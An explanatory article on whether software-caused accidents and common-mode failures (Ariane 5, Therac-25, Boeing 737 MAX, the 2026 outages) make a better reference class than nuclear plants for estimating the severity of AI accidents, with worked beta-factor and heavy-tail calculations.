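# Software-caused accidents and fleet-wide failures as a reference class for AI accidents

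## What the comparison claims and the terms it needs

Forecasters can use software-caused accidents to estimate how much harm an accident with artificial intelligence (AI) could do. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so the standard approach is to use a reference class, a set of past cases from which to estimate how likely or how severe a new kind of event is. An insurer, for example, prices fire cover for a house that has never burned by looking at how often other houses burn. People disagree about which reference class to use for AI. The usual choice is nuclear power and heavy industry. Another option is software-caused accidents, where one mistake can be repeated across thousands or millions of copies. The best-known cases involve the Therac-25 radiation machine, the Ariane 5 rocket, the trading firm Knight Capital, the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the security company CrowdStrike, whose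 faulty update crashed computers around the world in 2024.

AI's own loss record is short and mostly concerns matters other than accidents. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that only deploy AI rarely appear. Insurers have no history of settled claims for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tries to price such agents, and therefore takes its kinds of loss from 10,037 recorded security incidents and its dollar amounts from outside sources such as cyber-insurance claims.

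Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned in its share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026) argues in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that it should require the same for the most severe AI risks.

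Any such exercise has to borrow, and what it borrows largely fixes the result. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, writes the borrowing down as a formula. Suppose an AI-driven robot takes over the picking of goods in a warehouse. Start from the known distribution of picking times for older robots, and then allow a small probability ε that something extreme happens instead:

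$$F_{AI}(t) = (1-\varepsilon)\,F_{old}(t) + \varepsilon\,F_{extreme}(t)$$

Data on the older robots give the first term, but not ε or the shape of the extreme part. Perrier leaves both to expert judgement until data on AI come in. The answer to a question about catastrophes depends almost entirely on those two quantities, and an expert who has been reading about reactor meltdowns may well choose them differently from one who has been reading about bad software updates.

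The available comparisons for AI accidents differ widely in the size of their losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers, brokers and AI researchers, compares the more ordinary sort of AI catastrophe to the CrowdStrike outage, which it estimates caused tens of billions of dollars in US losses. For the worst sort, it cites the attacks of September 11, 2001, at roughly $150 billion, and the COVID-19 pandemic, at $20 trillion, which is at least two hundred times the CrowdStrike figure.

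### Why plants, and why software instead

Nuclear power is an attractive comparison because it has a long record that includes disasters, and because insurers have already priced the risk of them. Early nuclear insurers put the risk of a serious accident at about 1 in 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), while a government-commissioned report put it at 1 in 20,000. The accident record later showed that the insurers were closer, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) argues directly from nuclear power to AI, on the ground that AI's risks look as large and uncertain as those of nuclear power when it was new. Engineers have also long studied the reliability of nuclear and chemical plants, so methods are available as well as cases.

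A power plant is a single thing in a single place. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, the fullest of the statistical studies used below, assume that nuclear accidents occur independently of one another. They also report some nuclear experts' view that every reactor is unique, so nobody can assign a risk to any particular one. Neither the assumption nor the view fits a program that a company has copied a million times.

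Arnold and Toner wrote in *AI Accidents* (2021) that AI will be pervasive in a way that nuclear plants and the space shuttle never were, and they listed "systems with many instances" among the things likely to make AI accidents severe. Insurers now worry about the same thing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not a thousand losses at once from a failure further up the supply chain, which Kalinich called a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk."

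### Severity and its tail

Severity is how much harm one event does, in deaths or in money. Frequency is how often events happen. The two can move in opposite directions, as they did in nuclear power. Wheatley and colleagues collected data on 174 accidents that happened between 1946 and 2014, and found that accidents per reactor became much rarer after the 1970s. Among accidents costing more than $20 million, the median cost also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the largest accidents dominated the later period far more than the earlier one.

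Something similar may be happening in AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that harmful incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80 percent between 2023 and 2025, while the largest losses from single incidents appear to be growing. They warn that the incident data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. A falling accident rate is not by itself evidence that worst-case losses are shrinking.

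Deaths and financial losses also need to be treated separately. Wheatley and colleagues combine them by adding $6 million to an accident's cost for each life lost. This makes it easy to rank accidents on one scale, but an event that kills nobody and stops half the world's airlines can then rank above one that kills hundreds.

A severity distribution has a heavy tail when very large events are far more common than a bell curve or an exponential curve would allow. The usual model is a power law, in which the chance that a loss X exceeds some size x is

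$$P(X > x) = (x/u)^{-a} \quad \text{for } x > u$$

Here u is the smallest loss the model covers, and a is the tail index, with lower values meaning a heavier tail. Wheatley and colleagues estimate that a is about 0.55 for nuclear accidents since 1980. The table starts from accidents costing at least $20 million and gives the share that exceed larger amounts, first using this estimate and then using a much lighter tail.

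| Cost exceeds | Tail index 0.55 | Tail index 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 28% | 1% |
| $2 billion | 7.9% | 0.01% |
| $20 billion | 2.2% | 0.0001% |

Each tenfold increase in size divides the chance by about 3.5 in the first column and by 100 in the second. An exponential curve that started at the same $20 million and matched the first column at $200 million would put the chance of exceeding $2 billion at about one in a million.

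When a is 1 or less, the mean of the distribution is infinite. Real losses are finite, but their average never settles as the record grows, and one event makes up a large part of the total. By the rule Wheatley and colleagues use, that event's share is roughly 1 − a, which gives 45 percent for nuclear power. The 2011 Fukushima disaster actually accounts for close to 60 percent.

Small errors in *a* greatly change the estimated share of accidents above $20 billion. Earlier studies, which had fewer accidents to analyze, put *a* between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.8, only 0.4 percent of the accidents in the table would exceed $20 billion, less than a fifth of the share at 0.55.

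Forecasters could try to avoid these problems by modelling the technology itself instead of using a reference class. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic safety analysis, which lists the ways a plant could fail and gives each a probability and a cost. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares the results with 99 recorded nuclear events. The analysis predicted a thin tail, but the recorded losses followed a heavy-tailed power law.

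### Faults, failures and fleets

An invented scenario in Arnold and Toner's paper illustrates three more terms. A maker of driverless taxis sends all its cars an update that slows them down when the camera detects a human face close ahead. Buses in several cities are carrying posters of Bruce Springsteen. The taxis stop short beside the buses, causing thousands of collisions.

The fault is the defect in the software, which here is its inability to distinguish a printed face from a real one. Every car has had this fault since the update, even if it never encounters one of those buses. A failure occurs when a system does the wrong thing because of a fault, so each sudden stop beside a bus is a separate failure. The fleet is all the units in service that run the same software or AI model, which here means every taxi with the update.

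"Fault" needs a slightly broader meaning to cover AI models. Nobody writes a trained model line by line, so there may be no wrong instruction to find. The defect is then a tendency the model acquired in training, and every copy has it. Trout and colleagues note that a fraudulent email can fool an employee much as a malicious prompt can hijack an AI agent, but employees' minds are not all updated on the same day, as copies of a model can be.

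Some safety engineers would object to the word "failure" here. Entropic Thoughts' *Software Never Fails*, a blog essay in the tradition of system-theoretic accident analysis, reserves the word for a component that works as designed until something happens to it and then stops, such as a fan blade that snaps. Code does not wear out, so when a program does harm, the error was in the design from the start. To avoid picking convenient examples, the essay's author asked a language model for ten famous software accidents and got nine, because Knight Capital was listed twice. The essay argues that in all nine the software did what its design allowed.

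This is partly a disagreement about words, and "failure" keeps its wider meaning below. The useful part is that chance lies in the metal of a fan blade, but for ordinary software it lies in the circumstances, such as whether anyone ever types fast enough or hangs the particular poster that exposes the fault. It therefore makes much more sense to ask how often those circumstances occur than how often the code breaks.

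Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two copies can answer the same question differently. The copies still share the same probability of a bad answer. The essay counts this unreliability as a property of the design too, which seems right.

### When software counts as the cause

Hardly any of these accidents had a single cause. On the 737 MAX, a sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow failed, and the flight software pushed the nose down in response. Arnold and Toner trace the crashes further back, to the rush to compete with an Airbus model. At Knight Capital, an operator switched on a setting without knowing that one server still connected it to old code. The Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft lost in 1999, had one module that used pounds of force while the rest used newtons.

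An accident is software-caused if the software gave the harmful command or information, or withheld one that it should have given, and if a version without the fault would have avoided most of the harm with everything else unchanged. A stricter rule that software must be the only cause would leave almost nothing in the class, while counting every accident that better software could have prevented would include nearly every accident where a computer was present. "Software" includes its requirements, settings and updates, since a program that correctly carries out a bad requirement does as much damage as one with a coding error.

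The 737 MAX crashes pass this test, even though a broken sensor was also involved. Knight Capital's loss passes too, because the same operator could have switched on the same setting harmlessly if the old code had been gone. A power cut that stops a data centre does not pass. Deliberate attacks are also excluded because they are not accidents, although an attack can still show how far a shared fault reaches. The test does not assign blame, and an accident in this class may belong just as well in a class of sensor accidents or management accidents.

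### The claim in four premises

With these terms, the case for using the software record comes down to four premises.

1. Developers deploy AI systems as many copies of one model, or as close relatives of it.
2. Copies share faults, and so they fail together.
3. Failing together gives AI accidents a heavier severity tail than accidents at independent plants have.
4. Forecasts of AI accident severity should therefore lean on the software record.

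Premise 1 includes "close relatives" because a fleet may not have a clear boundary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a small number of models underpin applications in health care, finance and education, and even models from separate developers may share weaknesses because they have come to process information in similar ways. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also predicts that many AI agents will run on a few similar models if current trends continue.

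Premise 3 requires AI losses to be heavier-tailed than nuclear losses, so showing that they will be heavy-tailed is not enough. Trout and colleagues come closest to asserting the premise when they write that single points of failure in AI create "textbook conditions for heavy-tailed loss distributions". But nuclear accidents already have a very heavy tail, with a tail index of about 0.55, and one accident caused more than half of all the damage.

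The word "together" in premise 2 is imprecise. Copies of a program can all fail within the same minute, or one by one over months as each meets the condition that exposes the fault. Systems can also fail together without sharing any fault, when one service stops and others that depend on it stop in turn. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of cascade from common-mode failure, in which several systems fail because of one shared weakness, and notes that correlated failures alone do not prove a cascade.

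## What a common-mode failure is

In a common-mode failure, also called a common-cause failure, several units fail because of one shared cause, and each would have failed even if the others had kept working. The idea matters most to engineers who rely on redundancy, or spare units. A hospital that buys a second emergency generator assumes that the two will rarely fail on the same night. This assumption is false if both generators draw on one tank of contaminated fuel. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, point out that designers usually leave the assumption unstated.

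Two generators can also fail on the same night without a common-mode failure. One may have a cracked hose and the other, by coincidence, a flat battery. Or the first may stop, leaving the second to power the whole hospital until it overheats. This is a cascade, because the second would have kept running if the first had. Repeated failure of one unit is not a common-mode failure either. A generator that stalls on every freezing night may fail twenty times from a single cause, but a second generator without that fault would power the hospital each time.

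Imagining a single repair helps distinguish common-mode failures from cascades and coincidences. If cleaning the fuel tank would have saved both generators, and repairing either generator would not have saved the other, the failure was common-mode. If repairing the first would have saved the second, it was a cascade. If no single repair would have saved both, it was a coincidence. Real accidents often involve more than one of these, as both main cases below do.

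### Shared faults and shared triggers

A fault's trigger is the condition that turns it into a failure, and engineers call the fault latent until that condition occurs. Except in a cascade or by coincidence, copies of a system fail at the same moment only if they share a fault and encounter its trigger at the same time.

Backup computers tend to satisfy both conditions, because a good backup runs the same program on the same data. Ashmore and colleagues give an example from NATS, the British air traffic control provider, which kept a second flight server in case the first one stopped. Recent changes had exposed a latent fault in the servers' software. When someone's action triggered the fault, the first server shut down, and so did the second. The outage affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers. A second identical pump gives some protection because pumps wear out at different times,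 but a second server running the same software on the same inputs doesn't protect against a fault in that software.

In June 2020, the three main flight control computers on an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down at Taipei. The pilots lost the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, but they braked manually and stopped about 30 feet from the end of the runway. According to Ashmore and colleagues, the same software had by then supported more than 8.7 million flights with no other known case of this kind. Other A330s presumably had the same fault, but the trigger occurred on only one aircraft, where it affected three copies of the software at once.

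The trigger determines how many machines a shared fault affects at once. A rare combination of events during a landing triggers the fault in one aircraft, while a particular date or a message sent to every machine can trigger it across a whole fleet. In the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, the faulty update was itself the trigger.

Designers can try to keep the trigger from reaching every copy of the software, for instance by connecting each copy to sensors on a different part of the aircraft. This helps if one sensor breaks and sends bad data, but it helps less if the aircraft really is in an unusual situation, because its working sensors all measure roughly the same thing.

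### The beta-factor model

Nuclear reliability engineers put a number on shared causes with the beta-factor model. The model divides each unit's failures into those that concern that unit alone and those whose cause hits every unit in the group. Beta (β) is the fraction in the second category. If each unit fails with probability p over some period, the chance that two units both fail is approximately

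$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2 + \beta p$$

The squared term is the probability that both components fail by coincidence, and βp is the probability that a shared cause makes both fail. Suppose p is 0.001. With no shared causes, the pair fails once in a million. With a β of 0.1, the first term is 0.00000081 and the second is 0.0001, so the pair fails about once in 10,000. A designer who assumed independence would underestimate the pair's failure rate by a factor of 100, even though nine out of ten component failures are independent.

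The table gives the chance that every installed unit fails.

| Units installed | No shared causes | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

With a β of 0.1, going from two units to three, or even to ten, barely reduces the risk of failure. Making each unit ten times more reliable makes an independent pair 100 times safer, but a pair with a β of 0.1 only about ten times safer. Even a β of 0.001 would double the pair's risk of failure compared with full independence. Consistent with this, safety assessments of nuclear plants find that common-cause failures are the main reason redundant systems are unavailable.

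β is hard to choose because joint failures are rare. Engineers also have to decide which components to group together, and they usually group those with a similar purpose, maker, maintenance or environment. Staff at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, and at Idaho National Laboratory have discussed revising the guidance on these groups and on shared causes that affect more than one reactor. They warn that the uncertainties can sometimes lead to overestimates. Reactors evidently aren't fully independent of each other either, so nuclear plants differ from software in this respect only by degree.

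For a design fault in identical programs with identical inputs, β is 1, so extra copies give no protection against the fault. β also depends on which computers are compared and over what period. It was close to 1 among the three computers in the A330 that landed at Taipei, but close to 0 between that aircraft and the rest of the fleet. A fault that strikes one machine a month gives a β near zero over any given minute and a much larger one over ten years.

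The model is also limited because it allows a unit to fail only alone or with all the others. That is tolerable for two generators, but for a million driverless taxis it leaves out every case in which a shared fault stops a hundred of them, or ten thousand.

### Ariane 5 Flight 501

The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its first Ariane 5 rocket on June 4, 1996. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The official inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to a calculation the rocket did not need.

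Ariane 5 steered using an inertial reference system, a unit that uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. The rocket carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup that the main computer was supposed to switch to if the active unit failed.

The units' software came almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4. One part of it aligned the unit before launch, and its results were meaningless after liftoff. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that, if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, controllers could resume it without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it for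 commonality with Ariane 4. The board presumed that they had not wanted to change software that worked.

The alignment code calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value became too large to fit.

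The developers had known that conversions could go wrong in this way. They identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent and partly because they reasoned that those three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification.

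Under that specification, a unit that encountered any software error had to report it and shut down its processor. Shutting down makes sense after a random hardware fault, because the backup is probably healthy. But 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, the backup's conversion failed and the backup shut down. The active unit shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later, although the hardware of both units still worked. ESA's summary of the findings, *Ariane 501* (1996), calls the two failures simultaneous, and for practical purposes they were, because the main computer had no running unit to switch to.

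The active unit was now sending diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the air pulled the boosters loose, and the self-destruct system fired. Protecting one conversion would have prevented the accident, but repairing either unit's hardware would not have.

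Testing could have exposed the fault. Engineers ran many simulations of the complete flight, but with software stand-ins for the inertial units. They had planned to include the real units but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. The Lions board blamed a broader habit of guarding against random failures and treating software as correct until someone showed otherwise. It recommended assuming that software is faulty until the best available methods demonstrate that it is correct. It also recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates after an error.

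Flight 501 destroyed one rocket, so it is an example of shared failure within a vehicle rather than across a fleet. Ariane 4 rockets had flown with the same type of unit and the same unprotected conversion, but the conversion never failed because their trajectory kept the value within range. On another Ariane 5 with a similar path, the value would presumably have gone out of range again. The launch schedule limited the damage more than anything in the design did, because the rockets flew one at a time and the board reported within seven weeks of the first loss.

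### The outages of November 2026

Investigators can easily recognize a common-mode failure when they can recover both units and read their memory. The outages that hit American companies and agencies between November 12 and 17, 2026 are harder to classify. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine of them and what was known at the time about how they began.

| Date | Affected | Reported trigger or cause |
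|---|---|---|
| Nov. 12 | Microsoft 365 | New servers, combined with software bugs |
| Nov. 13 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | New router, after which traffic flooded the network |
| Nov. 13 | Workday (payroll and staff software) | Recovery site wrote to live databases |
| Nov. 13 | Anthropic | Unknown |
| Nov. 16 | United Airlines | Unknown |
| Nov. 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug |
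| Nov. 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Security patch |
| Nov. 17 | Apple | Internal update |
| Nov. 17 | Marriott | Unknown |

The Microsoft and FAA outages did the most damage. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* that Microsoft's outage left 450 million users without email for nearly a day. One of the bugs behind it had gone unnoticed for three months. The FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, and Deutscher puts the resulting flight cancellations at more than 12,000.

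Officials denied that the outages were one attack, though they looked like one to many people. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told members of Congress that they were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", as quoted in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, agreed that the events looked connected but said the available evidence suggested otherwise, according to Newsday's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026).

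The repair test supports them so far. Nobody has named one repair that would have prevented any two of the failures on the list, such as those of the FAA's network and Workday's databases. Failures cascaded within individual events. Chase's bug, for instance, delayed online payments at other banks that did not have the bug. But the public record contains no fault shared between events.

Officials did suggest a weaker connection. AI tools had recently found thousands of security flaws, and Clayton said companies were patching on a "much larger scale" than before. Senator Mark Warner said the discoveries had put "enormous pressure" on governments and companies to fix the flaws. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a similar warning from former security officials that hurrying to fix flaws can itself cause downtime.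 If everyone was patching in a hurry for the same reason, that hurry might count as a common cause.

There is a reasonable argument for counting shared pressure, such as pressure to patch, as a common cause of failure. Nuclear engineers already treat similar maintenance as grounds for putting components in one common-cause group. Shared pressure can also produce clusters of failures. Suppose that 100 prominent companies and agencies each have a 1 percent chance of a newsworthy outage in a given week, independently of one another. Nine or more outages would then occur in about one week out of 1.2 million. If pressure to patch raised each chance to 3 percent, that would happen in about one week out of 310, which is thousands of times as often, even though no two of the 100 share a fault.

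But this kind of pressure only makes each company more likely to make its own mistake. In the example, learning that Microsoft had failed could raise the estimated chance of an outage at Chase to 3 percent at most. On Ariane 5, the failure of one inertial unit meant the other was practically certain to fail. Saying that both cases have a common cause would hide a large difference in how strongly one failure predicts another. It seems better to treat patching pressure as a shared influence on the failure rate, and to keep "common-mode failure" for cases where one fault or event directly brings down several units.

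The evidence for the pressure is thin. Hochstein notes that bank executives and the NSA had reportedly told Congress that fixing vulnerabilities had caused the outages, but he found explicit reporting of such work in only one case, the NSA's own. Five of the nine outages followed a technical change or a recovery exercise, which fits Clayton's phrase about maintenance, but the FAA was replacing old copper wiring and Workday was reportedly testing a backup. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that no one had fully explained anything. Other experts ABC News interviewed found the official account plausible.

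Increased attention may also explain part of the cluster. Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, notes that a Microsoft outage in September lasted longer and got less coverage. After one big outage, people are on edge and small ones become news. Marriott's sign-in trouble might not have made a national list in an ordinary week. This greatly affects the arithmetic above. If only five of the nine outages would normally have counted, a week with five or more would occur about once in 290 weeks, or every five or six years, without any extra pressure. Whittaker mainly blames decades of underinvestment in old systems, which would also be a shared influence, but a much slower one.

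Patching could still cause a true common-mode failure if the patch itself were defective. The NSA's network slowed down after the agency installed a fix for flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Many others had to install fixes for the same flaws, and a defect in such a fix would put the same new fault into all of their systems within days. None of the accounts of the November outages describes such a defect.

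## Shared faults that strike one machine at a time

If a shared fault has a rare and local trigger, such as an unusual sequence of keystrokes or a broken sensor on one aircraft, it does harm in one place at a time. The rest of the fleet keeps working, so people have some time to find the fault and stop the other machines.

The total harm then depends on how long people take. Suppose that each failure does harm h, that each machine fails λ times a year on average, and that N machines are in service. If T years pass between the first failure and the day someone stops the fleet, the expected total harm is

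$$H = h\,(1 + \lambda N T)$$

The 1 is the first failure, and λNT is the expected number of further failures. Suppose 1,000 identical elevators share a fault that each one triggers about once in 500 years, which makes two accidents a year across the fleet. The expected number of further accidents is 0.04 if the maker shuts them all down within a week of the first accident, and six if it takes three years. The designers largely determine h and λ, but T depends on whether people recognize that the fault is shared and are then willing to stop machines that nearly always work.

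### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals installed only eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients are known to have received massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. Three patients died of the overdose or its complications, though one already had terminal cancer. A fourth died of cancer before surgeons could replace the hip that the radiation had destroyed.

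The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. It made X-rays by firing an electron beam at a target, and this beam had to be about 100 times as strong as the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. Patients were in danger if the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The software had meanwhile begun setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. It should have checked for edits during that time, but a coding error made it stop checking after the first stage. Another part of the program read the correction and positioned the turntable for electrons, while the beam kept its X-ray settings.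 Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Only a fast typist could trigger the error, and this operator had become fast through practice.

The operator's patient had been prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. The beam overwhelmed the instruments that measured it, so the screen showed an underdose and the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The operator was used to harmless stoppages (another clinic had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days), so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam struck him again.

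A different coding error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While the machine was getting ready, its software ran a set-up routine several hundred times and added one to a counter on each pass. The program checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator happened to press "set" at that moment, with the turntable still in the position for lining up the patient. The patient should have received 86 rads in total and may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

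An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same fault that caused the Tyler overdoses, but it injured nobody. At the University of Chicago, the Therac-20's fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, when new students were learning to use it. After hearing about Tyler, a physicist there traced the problem to the students' odd ways of editing the screen. The Therac-20 had independent hardware circuits that kept the beam off when the settings were wrong. AECL left many of these interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded programming errors, yet put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

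### Why each hospital thought it was alone

US rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries to the government. AECL was therefore the only organization that could have seen the pattern, but its staff kept telling hospitals that no pattern existed.

After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it out. AECL's engineers called back three days later and said it could not. After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It modified the design and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Its letter asking American users to check the turntable did not mention that anyone had been hurt.

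Staff in Yakima saw a striped burn on a patient in December 1985, more than a year before the overdose described above. They X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL wrote to them that the machine could not have caused the damage and that there had "apparently been no other instances" of it. According to Tyler's physicist, AECL staff told him much the same a month later. They suggested an electrical problem, but an independent engineering firm looked for one and found none. The Tyler hospital put the machine back into service on April 7, 1986. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second man received a fatal dose.

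Disorganization may explain some of this. AECL said it first learned of the Georgia injury from a lawsuit in March 1986, and Leveson and Turner point to signs that the company had no procedure for following up accident reports. But it knew about the Hamilton accident when it reassured the hospitals in Yakima and Tyler.

The Tyler physicist, Fritz Hager, found the trigger by practicing with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that he had to type fast. AECL then told every hospital to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and disable the switch with tape. In May 1986 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the Therac-25 defective, but clinics kept using it under temporary instructions while AECL and the FDA argued over a permanent repair. The second Yakima overdose happened during this period. An AECL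 manager said that changes planned after Tyler, but not yet installed, would have prevented it. On February 10, 1987, 20 months after the first overdose, the FDA asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment.

### Boeing 737 MAX

Leveson and Turner considered the Therac-25 accidents unusual because the software had coding errors. They thought most computer-related accidents came from software that correctly carried out a bad requirement. The Boeing 737 MAX is a later example.

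The Boeing 737 MAX's larger engines changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the airflow, and it could activate again after the pilots had corrected it. The fullest account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

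Boeing relied on pilots to step in if MCAS malfunctioned, but it had removed MCAS from their manual with the FAA's approval. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had activated MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. In its safety assessment, Boeing had treated repeated activation as no worse than a single activation.

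Investigators recognized the problem much faster than AECL had. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to handle a runaway stabilizer. Its draft order mentioned MCAS, but the agency deleted the reference because it thought an unfamiliar name might confuse crews. The FAA's administrator later wrote that the agency had already decided by then that MCAS needed a design change. But Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the FAA's certification staff first reviewed MCAS in detail after the crash.

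The FAA let the aircraft keep flying after estimating in early December that, without a fix, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, with more than 2,900 deaths. The FAA assumed that 99 of every 100 pilots would respond correctly and that the fleet would reach 4,800 aircraft.

The FAA made that decision expecting a fix by July 2019, so it was weighing the risk over about seven months, not the 30 years covered by the forecast of 15 crashes. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for the full 30 years, 15 crashes would be one per 9,600 aircraft-years. The rate would be about twice that if the fleet took most of the period to reach full size. At those rates, the roughly 400 aircraft in service would together have had between a 1 in 40 and a 1 in 20 chance of another crash before July. That makes the decision easier to defend than the 30-year forecast suggests, but those are still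 poor odds to accept when a crash would kill nearly 200 people.

The estimate was probably also much too low. Boeing delivered almost 150 more aircraft over the next few months, bringing the fleet to 387. On February 14, 2019, the FAA's head of safety described the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one-off". Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, killing 157 people, about a month before Boeing's target date for the redesigned software. The fleet had flown only about 110 aircraft-years since the first crash, and by the FAA's figures, the chance of a second crash in that time was 1 or 2 percent.

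An FAA engineer then made a new estimate, which an official summarized as a 25 percent chance of another accident within 60 days, according to The Independent. If this referred to all 387 aircraft, it implies about one crash per 220 aircraft-years, 20 to 45 times the December rate. The engineer never finished the analysis, and two crashes are a small sample, but they are hard to reconcile with the December rate.

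Individual engineers in the FAA's Seattle office recommended grounding the aircraft, and by March 12 authorities in China, Britain, Germany and several other countries had grounded it. That evening the FAA said it had no basis to do the same. Its officials had trouble reading the first flight data, and the Transportation Department's inspector general, quoted by AVweb, found that early information about the aircraft's configuration suggested MCAS might not be involved. The next day, Boeing showed the FAA that the two flights had followed similar paths. It also described a part from the wreckage showing that the wing flaps had been up, the condition in which MCAS operates. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to a later letter from Senator Chuck Grassley to the agency.

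At the rate in the unfinished estimate, waiting those three days carried a risk of about 1.4 percent. The earlier delay of 132 days between the crashes did far more harm.

### The A320 recall

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue flight from Cancun to Newark suddenly lost altitude and diverted to Tampa with injured passengers. On November 28, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that its A320 family's flight controls needed. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025), sent to airlines the same day, narrowed the problem to one type of flight-control computer running software version L104.

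The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) immediately issued an emergency order requiring airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair site. It replaced the order with a revised version the following July. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) explains that, in the worst case, the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, could move violently enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

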